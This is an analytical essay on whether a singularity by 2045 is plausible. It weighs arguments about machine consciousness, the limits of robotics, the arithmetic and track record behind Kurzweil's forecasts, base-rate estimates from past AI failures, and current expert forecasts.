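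AI systems now do most of the coding at Anthropic, and in one test the best of them designed small experiments at least as well as human researchers. The evidence is weakest that they can choose which problems are worth solving or come up with ideas that open up new approaches. A sceptic could fairly argue that these abilities matter most in research. But if Hanson was right that progress comes mostly from many small innovations, AI could speed it up a great deal before producing any major new ideas.

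## Would a singularity need sentience or robot bodies?

AI research still relies on people for some abilities, such as choosing which problems are worth solving, but these don't obviously include sentience or the use of a body. Some writers, however, argue that machines can't get far without consciousness. If a singularity needed sentience or robots as well as adaptability, 2045 would look less likely.

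### Logan, Chalmers and the Chinese room

Logan (2017), in *Can Computers Become Conscious, an Essential Condition for the Singularity?*, assumes that a singularity requires consciousness and argues that computers lack what they would need for it. He holds that thinking is about preserving one's self, so a computer, which has no sense of self, has no thoughts. He adds that emotions improve human reasoning and that computers have none. He limits his conclusion about human-level intelligence to the computer technology of his time.

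His point about the self depends on what "thinking" means. If only activity that serves a self counts as thinking, then a program that proves a theorem isn't thinking, but mathematicians still get the proof. His point about emotions is stronger because it concerns performance. A researcher who feels uneasy about a result checks it again, and a machine would need something that did the same job, though it might not have to be a feeling. TasteVal could measure how well models choose experiments without settling whether they feel anything. If a lack of emotion does hold machines back, they should show poor judgement about which problems matter.

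The philosopher David Chalmers treats consciousness as a separate question. His paper *The Singularity* starts from Good's argument that machines that are better at designing machines will produce still better ones. In a reply to 26 commentaries on the paper, he defined a singularity as a rapid rise to superintelligence through successive generations of intelligent systems, without mentioning experience. When he lectured on the argument at Oxford in 2010, one of his further questions was whether systems in a post-singularity world would be conscious, which would have an obvious answer if a singularity required consciousness.

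The best-known argument against machine understanding is John Searle's Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, copies out the characters the rules prescribe, and passes them back. The answers are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker, yet he understands none of what he writes. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding, because the man does everything a computer does when it runs one.

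Searle's argument is about whether good answers show understanding, and it puts no limit on how good the answers can be. He assumes the room can pass for a native speaker, because otherwise the man's ignorance wouldn't be puzzling. If someone passes in a question about neural networks and the reply describes a better design, an engineer can use it to build a better network, whatever the man understood. The man would be hopelessly slow, but a computer following the same rules would not be. A sceptic could instead argue that a machine without understanding will fail on unfamiliar questions. Searle's story doesn't support that claim, which is about adaptability and can be checked with tests such as ARC-AGI-3.

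### Consciousness as a by-product of flexibility

A better reason to connect the two questions is that some scientific theories identify consciousness with a kind of information processing that an adaptable machine might need anyway.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped to develop one of them, the global neuronal workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they explain that the brain has many specialised processors that do jobs such as recognising faces or keeping balance, quickly and without awareness. A small part of the information enters a shared workspace, where all the processors can use it. The person can then talk about it, hold it in mind and combine it with other thoughts to do something new. For Dehaene and Naccache, entering this workspace is the same as becoming conscious. A conscious machine would have to make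 selected information available throughout the system. It would also have to monitor itself, for example by detecting its own errors and keeping track of what it doesn't know.

A collection of ten thousand narrow programs has the specialized processors that global workspace theory describes, but not the shared workspace. If the theory is right, a machine flexible enough to do research might well be conscious, but engineers wouldn't have to add consciousness separately, because it would come with the flexibility.

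Researchers use theories like this one to assess AI systems by looking for indicators, the properties that are important according to each theory. This is more informative than asking a chatbot about its feelings, since it learned to talk from people who describe theirs. But theories of consciousness come largely from comparing conscious and unconscious processing in people, all of whom are alive and have bodies. A theory could therefore leave out a necessary condition that all of them meet, just as someone who had only studied cars with full tanks might not realize that cars need fuel.

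### A workspace in Claude

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026) describes the most striking result of this kind so far. The company's researchers looked inside models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, for ideas the models could report if asked.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes on a long list of numbers, *h*. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, explains how the researchers calculated the effect of a small change at one layer on the final layer, both at that point in the text and later on. They averaged this effect over a thousand passages:

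J = average of ∂h(final layer) / ∂h(chosen layer)

They could use J to find, for each word in the model's vocabulary, the internal pattern that makes the model more likely to say that word at some point. Averaging separates ideas that the model is generally ready to talk about from those that only affect its words in one passage. Mathematicians call a table of effects like J a Jacobian, so Anthropic named the collection of patterns the "J-space".

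The researchers selected the patterns only for their connection to speech, but Claude also used them in reasoning it didn't put into words. When Claude was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the pattern for "spider" appeared partway through its reasoning, and it answered 8. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6. They also replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" while Claude answered questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. All four answers changed to the correct ones for China, so Claude was using the same internal idea of the country in all four tasks.

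Another experiment separated flexible processing from automatic processing. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. Removing the most active J-space patterns left Claude fluent and able to find facts in a text, but its score on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

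This structure emerged in training without anyone designing it. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that a workspace may be a general solution that both brains and machines arrive at when they must chain steps of reasoning. That would fit the idea that adaptable machines acquire a workspace without anyone trying to make them conscious.

The resemblance to the brain is incomplete. In people, information enters the workspace suddenly and all at once, but the evidence for this in Claude is preliminary. Loops of neurons keep the brain's workspace active, whereas signals in Claude pass through the layers once for each fragment of text. Claude also has no body that could produce pain or pleasure, and a conversation does not change its weights. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* does not claim that Claude has separate specialised processors like those in the theory.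 The paper's method also selects patterns because they affect what the model says later, so it is less surprising that they influence a lot of its processing.

None of this shows that Claude feels anything. Philosophers distinguish access consciousness, the ability to report information, reason with it and act on it, from phenomenal consciousness, which means having experiences. Anthropic claims evidence only for the functions of access consciousness, and thinks it unclear whether any experiment could settle whether Claude has experiences. Dehaene and Naccache expect the puzzle of experience to disappear once scientists explain access well enough, but this view is contested. Neither side is neutral, since Anthropic sells the model and the two neuroscientists are defending their own theory. Dehaene also acknowledges using Claude Opus 4.8 to help with the first draft of the commentary.

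### What the surveys found

Opinion surveys can't settle the question either, but they show how unsure people are. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and a nationally representative sample of 838 people in the United States. The median estimate of the chance that AI with subjective experience would exist by 2024 was 1% among the researchers and 5% among the public.

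In early 2025, *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) surveyed a smaller group of 67 experts in digital minds, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. Their median estimates were a 90% chance that computers capable of experience are possible in principle, a 20% chance that they will exist by 2030, and a 65% chance by 2100. People who find such minds likely or important may be overrepresented, according to the report. The two surveys, both done before Anthropic's finding, asked different people about different years, so the difference between 1% and 20% isn't a trend.

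Sentience could still affect the pace of progress indirectly. An automated laboratory would get its millions of researchers by copying AI systems, and it would retrain or delete those it no longer needed. If people came to believe these systems could suffer, they might restrict copying, retraining and deletion. The experts in *Futures with Digital Minds* expected substantial disagreement about whether such minds exist and what interests they have, so any restrictions might differ considerably between countries.

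### Software doesn't need hands, but factories do

A software intelligence explosion needs no robots, because AI researchers can run their code on chips that people have already installed.

Making more chips, however, takes physical work. Someone has to dig foundations, install and repair the machines that make chips, lay cables and build power plants. If the supply of chips stopped growing, effective compute would grow about threefold a year instead of about elevenfold, by Genewein and colleagues' estimates. Growth might slow further because researchers would have no extra chips for experiments.

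That supply could still grow without robots, because people build factories now and AI could help them do it faster, but the lack of robots would limit the speed. Suppose a power plant takes five years, two for design and planning and three for construction. If AI made the first stage instant, the plant would still take three years, which is the same kind of limit that Amdahl's law puts on research. For chip production to keep accelerating as software might, machines would also have to do most of the building, including building more machines like themselves.

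### How far have general-purpose robots come?

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who started building humanoid robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1992, reviews his own predictions every year. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) expects the dexterity of robots in practical use to stay "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He says that the humanoids companies now promote run for minutes on a battery, can't recharge themselves and need a person to help them up after a fall. When companies show robots handling objects in front of an audience, a person operates them remotely.

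Safety is a mechanical problem as well as a software one. Factory robots have a red button that cuts the power to their motors, but a walking robot may fall on someone if its motors stop. Brooks estimates that the danger grows with roughly the cube of the robot's weight, so a robot twice as heavy is about eight times as dangerous. Many manufacturers have responded by making lighter robots, which are too weak to support an elderly person.

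The table shows some of the predictions Brooks made in 2018, with his assessments from January 2026 and from a second review later that year (*House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*).

| Ability | Earliest date, set in 2018 | State in 2026, according to Brooks |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterous hands, generally available | 2030 | Very slow progress; suction grippers are much better |
| Getting around almost any American home | Lab demonstration 2026; expensive product 2030; affordable product 2035 | No lab demonstration |
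| Physical help for the elderly with several tasks | 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one task |
| Carrying a package from a vehicle into a house | Lab demonstration 2025; in use 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
| Seeming as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | 2048 | Nowhere near |
| Understanding its own existence, or people's, as a six-year-old understands people | After 2049 | Still open |

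These are all earliest dates, so Brooks's predictions count as correct even if a robot arrives decades later or never. His record is good evidence that robot companies set unrealistic schedules, but it doesn't help much in predicting when the robots will come. He also runs a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, which gives him a commercial reason to doubt the ones with legs. But he quotes a December 2025 Wall Street Journal report in which executives of rival humanoid companies also said that people were expecting too much and that getting the robots to do useful work was still the hard part.

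Robots with narrower jobs have done much better. One company Brooks founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. Driverless taxis cope with far more varied surroundings, and an estimate based on Waymo's public disclosures put its fleet at about 1,800 cars in August 2025. During a power cut in San Francisco that December, Waymo's cars encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. Waymo had designed them to treat such lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm, and the requests piled up while stationary cars blocked junctions. Even if each car seldom needs help, a fleet can need many people when something unusual affects all the cars at once.

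### The case for faster progress

According to Brooks, the head of one humanoid robot company has said that its kind of robot will be in 10% of American households, or about 13 million, by 2030. Even if 10,000 were already doing useful housework in 2026, the number would have to grow sixfold every year. Launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew by 38% a year for eight years, which Brooks considers very fast for a complex technology. At that rate, it would take 22 years to go from 10,000 robots to 13 million.

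A more convincing reason for optimism is that learning from data overtook hand-written rules in speech recognition after decades of slow progress, and the same could happen with movement. Brooks thinks this is unlikely within ten years because companies train robots largely on camera images, which leave out the forces that a hand feels and has to control. He also argues that learning may be the wrong approach altogether, but concedes that this argument may be wrong.

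AI could also do more of the engineering. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7, working without human help, completed a set of robotics tasks about 20 times faster than the fastest human team had less than a year earlier. The figure is the company's own and covers only tasks that people had already completed, so we can't infer much from it about whether a robot will soon be able to change a bed. If a software explosion came first, millions of AI engineers could work on robot hands. But they would still need time to build and test physical prototypes, so robotics would probably speed up less than software.

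Robots also need fewer abilities in factories than in homes, because engineers can put every part in a known place and keep children out. Brooks expects robots with specialised grippers to create enormous markets without matching the human hand. A collection of them could do much of the work of a production line, much as Drexler's specialised services would divide up research. Construction and repair are harder to automate because the surroundings keep changing. Simon predicted in 1960 that people would keep an advantage in rough physical surroundings, and that part of his forecast has held up well.

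## Where does the date 2045 come from, and what do past failures say about it?

Kurzweil got the date 2045 from the price of computing, not from progress in robotics or an estimate of how fast AI could improve itself. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which he took as the sign of human-level AI, and that the singularity would follow in 2045.

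### The arithmetic

AI Impacts, a research project that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs the calculation in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. Kurzweil put the capacity of a human brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Rounding the world's population up to ten billion gives 10²⁶ for all human brains combined. He then asked how much computing capacity the world would build in a year if it spent a trillion dollars, or a billion lots of $1,000.

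| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second that $1,000 buys | 10¹⁷, or perhaps 10²⁰ with specialised chips | 10²⁶ |
| Yearly spending on computing | $10¹² | $10¹² |
| Capacity built that year | 10²⁶ to 10²⁹ | 10³⁵ |
| Capacity of all human brains | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Ratio of machines to brains | 1 to 1,000 | 1 billion |

Kurzweil chose 2045 because he expected machines to be a billion times more powerful than humanity by then. He thought machines merely equal to humanity would not change life profoundly enough to be called a "singularity".

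A hundredfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves the date by only about seven years if computing power per dollar doubles every year, because a hundredfold increase takes between six and seven doublings. Moravec's estimate was a hundred times lower than Kurzweil's, and one of Sandberg's was the same as Kurzweil's.

The choice of a billion is harder to defend. AI Impacts can't see why the events of the mid-2040s would transform the world if those of the early 2030s didn't, and suggests that a billion makes more sense as an upper limit. If the ratio grows by the same factor each year, from 1 in 2032 to a billion in 2045, it passes a thousand in about 2036 and a million in about 2041. The calculation gives no reason to prefer any of these thresholds. AI Impacts also points out a smaller mistake in how Kurzweil compares all living brains with the machines built in a single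 year. He should have counted every machine in use, though this makes little difference if computers last only a few years.

### The growth rate that 2045 needs

A bigger problem is how quickly the price of computing has to fall. A billionfold gain takes about 30 doublings, and fitting them between 2032 and 2045 requires one about every five months. But in the official questions and answers for *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil says that the power of information technology doubles "about every year", or a billionfold in thirty years. At that rate, a billionfold gain starting in 2032 would take until 2062.

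He expected the doubling time itself to get shorter, which gave his forecast some leeway. Elsewhere in the same answers he also gives a higher starting point, saying that by 2030 $1,000 will buy 10¹⁹ calculations per second, a thousand times the power of a human brain. Even from there, reaching 10²⁶ by 2045 takes a doubling every eight months.

Prices have fallen more slowly than that. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation. He offers this as proof that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity". The improvement is enormous, but it amounts to 13.5 doublings, or one every 16 or 17 months. Doubling every year would have given a factor of at least 260,000. At the pace he reports, a billionfold gain takes about forty years, so even if computing power reaches the early-2030s figure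 on time, it would not reach the mid-2040s figure until the 2070s.

In a 2024 interview with Science Friday, Kurzweil described the history of computing prices as "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph". Such a line means a constant doubling time, but his date of 2045 depends on the line bending sharply upwards.

A billionfold gain by 2045 is not absurd if we count better algorithms, which Kurzweil's calculation leaves out. His calculation also holds spending at a trillion dollars a year. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware per dollar 1.5-fold. Together those give 4.5-fold annual growth, which would multiply effective compute by a billion in about 14 years with no increase in spending. But most of that gain would come from software, and it would be a gain over today's AI systems, not over all human brains.

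### Where the software was supposed to come from

AI Impacts quotes Kurzweil as calling hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and the software of intelligence "even more critical". He planned to get the software by reverse-engineering the brain. The resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, databases of scans were doubling too, and he expected working models of the brain to follow soon. In the questions and answers, he calls it "conservative" to expect effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s.

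Kurzweil makes no calculation for this part of the argument like the one he makes for hardware. He shows that the amount of data was growing exponentially, but doesn't say how much data is enough, or how quickly researchers turn data into understanding. As AI Impacts notes, he never compares the speed of software and hardware progress, so his argument doesn't show that both will be ready at the same time. He also describes machines that redesign themselves in ever faster cycles, but he doesn't estimate how fast those cycles would run when he calculates the date.

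### Allen and Greaves's objection

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and funded a large brain-research institute, criticized this part of the argument in October 2011 in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an MIT Technology Review article he wrote with his colleague Mark Greaves. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out their reasoning. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and there are only three ways to get the software: understand the brain scientifically, copy a brain without fully understanding it, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves expected none of them to succeed by 2045.

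Allen and Greaves argued that understanding would come too slowly because of a "complexity brake". According to extracts in *Existential risk from AI*, the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Discoveries in neuroscience arrive irregularly and sometimes overturn findings that researchers thought were settled. Copying a brain doesn't avoid the problem, since a perfect scan shows where the parts are but not how each part behaves. Allen and Greaves thought that efforts to build AI from scratch were far from their goal and subject to the same brake. They observed that AI programs were still brittle and couldn't generalise outside their own areas, which is the sceptic's point about adaptability.

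Kurzweil (2011) replied to Allen within a week in *Kurzweil responds*. He complained that Allen did not appear to have read the book, since the article cited only an essay from 2001 and didn't address the book's arguments. In the book, Kurzweil answers the complexity brake by arguing that much of the brain's detail is random and that a region can be easier to describe than the neurons inside it. For example, modeling a single transistor takes complicated physics, but an engineer can describe a circuit that multiplies two numbers without any of that physics.

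That reply is fair in principle, but Kurzweil still had to show that brain regions are simple in this way and that neuroscientists would find the simple descriptions on time. Allen and Greaves gave no measure of how fast brain science was moving or how far it had to go. AI Impacts says that a reader therefore can't work out from their article whether slow progress would miss a particular date.

Fifteen years later, both sides have been partly wrong. Allen and Greaves were right about the brain. The mid-2020s have passed and neuroscientists still do not have effective models of all its regions, so Kurzweil's schedule has slipped by his own account of what human-level AI needed. But AI improved anyway, through the approach Allen and Greaves had the lowest opinion of. Large neural networks trained on data became the leading method within a few years of their article, and building them did not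 require an understanding of human cognition.

So Kurzweil may turn out to be nearly right about 2029 for a reason he didn't give. That would be some evidence that his instincts are good, but not much evidence that the method he used to get 2045 is reliable.

### The same date for a different event

Kurzweil has not changed his dates. He told Science Friday in 2024 that he was sticking with 2045 and that a computer would probably pass the Turing test before 2029. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, a summary of a later podcast, quotes him as saying that he first predicted in 1999 that AGI would arrive by 2029, and that "I still predict 2029".

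Kurzweil's description of what will happen in 2045 has changed more than the date. In the 2005 answers, he called people's merger with their technology "just the precursor" to the singularity, which would come when machines improved themselves too fast for unenhanced people to follow. In the 2024 book, he defines the singularity as expanding our brains with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud. MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025) quotes his prediction that by 2045 people will have fully merged with AI and their intelligence will "expand a millionfold".

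The newer version is easier in that a million is a thousand times less than a billion, but much harder in that it requires connecting millions of brains to the cloud. That would take a safe device that reaches an enormous number of neurons, as well as years of medical trials, whereas a software intelligence explosion could in theory happen inside existing data centres. Someone could therefore reasonably expect runaway AI progress before 2045 and still think Kurzweil's merger will be late.

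### Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil often cites his past accuracy. TWiT, a technology broadcaster, reports his claim that he made 147 predictions and got 86% right, but he graded them himself. For their 2014 study of famous AI predictions, Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers score the forecasts for 2009 in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The volunteers judged fewer than half of them true or mostly true. When Armstrong repeated this in 2020 with the book's forecasts for 2019, the volunteers judged more than half outright false.

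Getting nearly half of a long list of specific ten-year technology forecasts right is not bad, and most people would do worse. The drop in accuracy between 2009 and 2019 is more worrying for the 2045 prediction, which was forty years away when he wrote his book, because it is what we would expect if his errors grow with time.

His 2005 answers were more accurate about the speed of computers than about the treatments and machines that people would have to develop using cheaper computing. He said that supercomputers would reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second around the end of the decade, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011. He also said that biotechnology would peak in the second decade of the century, when people would be able to overcome most major diseases and dramatically slow ageing. Neither happened. He expected cheap table-top machines in the 2020s that could make almost any product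 from raw materials, and there is little sign of those either.

Kurzweil, when asked about the ridiculous predictions of earlier futurists, replied that they had generally lacked a sound theory of how technology evolves. He compared progress to a gas, whose pressure we can predict even though we can't predict the path of any one molecule. The comparison works for the average price of computing, which depends on thousands of companies and has followed a steady trend for decades. A singularity is more like a single molecule, because it would happen once and may depend on a few discoveries that nobody has made yet.

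### Do experts forecast any better?

In a 2012 paper, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of human-level AI and concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Sceptics could cite this finding, since it implies that knowing the field does not improve a forecast.

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, discovered that the finding came from a spreadsheet mistake. The public data had no column that recorded who was an expert. It did have one for predictions based on "expert authority", which seems to have meant either an expert's unexplained intuition or a non-expert's reliance on experts. This column marked 62 predictions, the same as the number of experts Armstrong and Sotala reported. Both agreed that there had been an error.

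As a result, an AI researcher who gave reasons for a date counted as a non-expert, while Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the Life article about Shakey, counted as an expert. Good, Moravec, Brooks and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups, so it isn't surprising that the groups looked alike.

Armstrong then divided the predictions by who had made them:

| Who made the prediction | Human-level AI 10 to 25 years away | More than 75 years away |
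|---|---|---|
| Researchers working specifically on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other people | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

He warned that the data were very sparse, but people who chose to work on AGI were about twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years. That may be because they know more about it, or because people who think a goal is close are more likely to work on it.

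The table also shows why a list of old forecasts can't represent a whole field's opinion. A list split equally between AGI researchers and futurists would have about 50% of its dates in the 10-to-25-year range, while a list of other AI researchers and the general public would have 20%. Most of the forecasts Muehlhauser examined came from futurists and a single series of interviews, so the common impression that "experts" keep promising AI in twenty years comes largely from whose forecasts were collected.

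Still, every group except "other people" favoured that range. Twenty years is close enough to be exciting and far enough away that the forecaster may have retired by then. The economist John Quiggin repeats an old comparison in the subtitle of *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), a post that reprints his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book: "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away".

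The joke fits Good, whose expected date kept getting later, but it doesn't really fit Kurzweil. The year 2045 was forty years away when he published it, and he hasn't changed it, so it is now nineteen years away. He may well be wrong, but his prediction can be checked in 2045.

### What seventy years of failure are worth

One way to turn failure into a probability is Laplace's rule of succession, the formula Yudkowsky used for coin tosses. After *n* failures and no successes, it gives the next trial a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success. The chance of another failure is therefore (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), and of one more after that (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3). When these fractions are multiplied together, nearly everything cancels, and the chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is:

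*m*/(*n* + *m* + 1)

Suppose each year since the Dartmouth conference of 1956 counts as one failed attempt at human-level AI. That makes 70 failures by the end of 2026, with 19 more attempts through 2045. The chance of success by then is 19/90, or about 21%.

By this rule, a person who knew nothing about AI except that it had failed for seventy years should still give it a one-in-five chance of succeeding by 2045. The record of failure alone can't justify saying that AI will almost certainly not succeed by then.

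The figure of 21% isn't solid either, because it depends on what counts as a trial.

| What counts as a trial | Failures so far | Trials left to 2045 | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each year since 1956 | 70 | 19 | 21% |
| Each month since 1956 | 840 | 228 | 21% |
| Each year since 2012, when large neural networks began to take over | 14 | 19 | 56% |
| Each unit of research effort, if the next 19 years hold three times as much as the last 70 | 70 | 210 | 75% |
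| Each dated forecast of general intelligence | 7 | 1 | 11% |

The choice of starting point matters a great deal, unlike the choice between years and months. Someone who thinks hand-written programs could never have worked has no reason to count the decades spent on them. Measuring effort instead of time matters even more, because the researchers of the 1960s were few and had little computing power, so one year of work in the 2020s may equal a great many of theirs. The factor of three is only an illustration, but not an extreme one.

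The last row is closest to what sceptics usually have in mind. Good, Simon and Minsky made seven dated forecasts of general intelligence whose deadlines have passed, not counting the one that Minsky denied. All seven failed, so the rule gives the next forecast one chance in nine of being right. But Good made four of the seven, and the three men knew one another's work and shared many mistakes. The forecasts are therefore closer to two or three independent trials than to seven, which would raise the chance to between 20% and 25%.

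Laplace's rule is also flawed because it gives success a probability of 1/2 before the first trial. Someone applying it in 1956 would have been 99% sure of human-level AI by 2026. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy on what he called semi-informative priors, Tom Davidson replaced the 1/2 with a chance of about 1 in 300 for the first year. If each calendar year is one trial, that change lowers the chance of success between now and 2045 from 21% to about 5%. Davidson also tried counting researchers and computation instead of years, which raised the estimate again.

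Depending on which sensible choices we make, estimates based on the record range from about 5% to 75%, which is a reason not to be confident in either direction. To narrow the range, we have to look at what present systems can do and how fast they are changing, and the failures of 1960 are little help with that.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Many forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress, so we also can't infer from past failures that forecasters always overestimate it. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best AI score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected about 13% by the middle of 2022, but the actual score was about 50%.

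In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The median answer was 2030 among AI experts and 2035 among superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests). Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

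These misses don't cancel out Simon's and Minsky's, because they concern a different sort of event. A benchmark is a fixed target with a clear score, and developers have every reason to aim at it. Recent forecasters expected AI to succeed at olympiad mathematics later than it did, but that success may not bring general intelligence any more than winning at chess did. Their errors do show that we can't decide whether to move a forecast's date later or earlier just because the forecast is about AI.

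### What current forecasters expect

The forecasts people make today look wildly inconsistent until one reads what they are about.

In July 2026, the combined estimate on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, was that "weakly general" AI would arrive in August 2028. To qualify, a single system must pass a short list of tests, including a school exam and an old video game. The estimate for the "first general AI system" was October 2032. Its tests are harder and include having a robot assemble a complicated model car, so the date partly reflects forecasters' views about robot dexterity.

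In a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, 2,778 AI researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In a survey a year earlier, the date had been 2060. But when asked about occupations instead of tasks, the researchers in the 2023 survey gave 2116 as the 50% date for machines that could fully automate all of them. An occupation is made of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close together. The 69-year gap suggests that many of the researchers had no settled view and that neither date should be taken too literally.

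The Forecasting Research Institute's panel counts a system as AGI only if it beats a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. In a survey the institute ran in April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that it does arrive before 2100, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly half of 80%, or 40%, and their chance for 2045 must be somewhat lower.

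The AI Futures Project bases its forecast on a trend instead of a poll. In a timelines update of April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and a colleague estimated that AI's time horizon, the length of task an AI can finish, doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. Kurzweil used a similar method with chips, but task length is a better measure than the price of a calculation because it is much closer to what we want to know. The project's method still shares a weakness with his, because someone has to decide how long a horizon is long enough.

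| Who | What they are dating | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a short list of tests | August 2028 |
| Kurzweil | Human-level AI, shown by the Turing test | 2029 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a harder list, with a robot task | October 2032 |
| Kurzweil | The singularity, now described as a merger with AI | 2045 |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | Better than top professionals at all mainly non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 |
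| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Better than top professionals at all mainly non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can fully automate every occupation | 50% by 2116 |

Only Kurzweil gives a date for a singularity. His 2045 is five years before the experts' 2050, but the experts' date is for machines reaching the human level, which he expects sixteen years before the singularity. None of the forecasts is about AI taking over AI research, the event that matters most for runaway progress. That could happen before AI masters every office job.

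### Two probabilities

A singularity by 2045 would require AI to take over most of AI research in time, and the automated research would then have to sustain its own acceleration. A person can be confident about one of these and doubtful about the other, so it is useful to give each a separate probability and multiply them. The percentages below are illustrations, not estimates.

| Position | Broad research automation by 2045 | It then sustains itself | Both |
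|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts both | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Expects automation but also strong bottlenecks | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Doubts automation but not what would follow | 30% | 60% | 18% |
| Expects both | 80% | 60% | 48% |

Failed forecasts of thinking machines are relevant to the first column. Someone might lower 80% to 30% because of them, which would cut the total from 48% to 18%. They provide almost no evidence about the second column, because nobody has automated most of AI research and observed what happened. That number depends on things like the returns to research effort and how much experiments depend on compute, and the data on these are few and recent. Tadepalli's 49% doesn't belong in the second column because it isn't a probability.

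Multiplying the chance of automation by 2045 by the chance that it leads to runaway progress hides the effect of timing. If AI takes over research in 2030, the loop has fifteen years to run, and companies have time to build chip factories and researchers to get around obstacles. If it happens in 2044, even a real acceleration would barely have begun by 2045. Suppose the chance of broad automation is 40% by 2035 and 30% between 2036 and 2045, and the chance of runaway progress before the end of 2045 is 40% in the early case and 20% in the late one. The total chance of runaway progress is then 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 22%. Moving 20 percentage points from the late period to the early one raises it to 26%, although the chance of automation by 2045 is still 70%.
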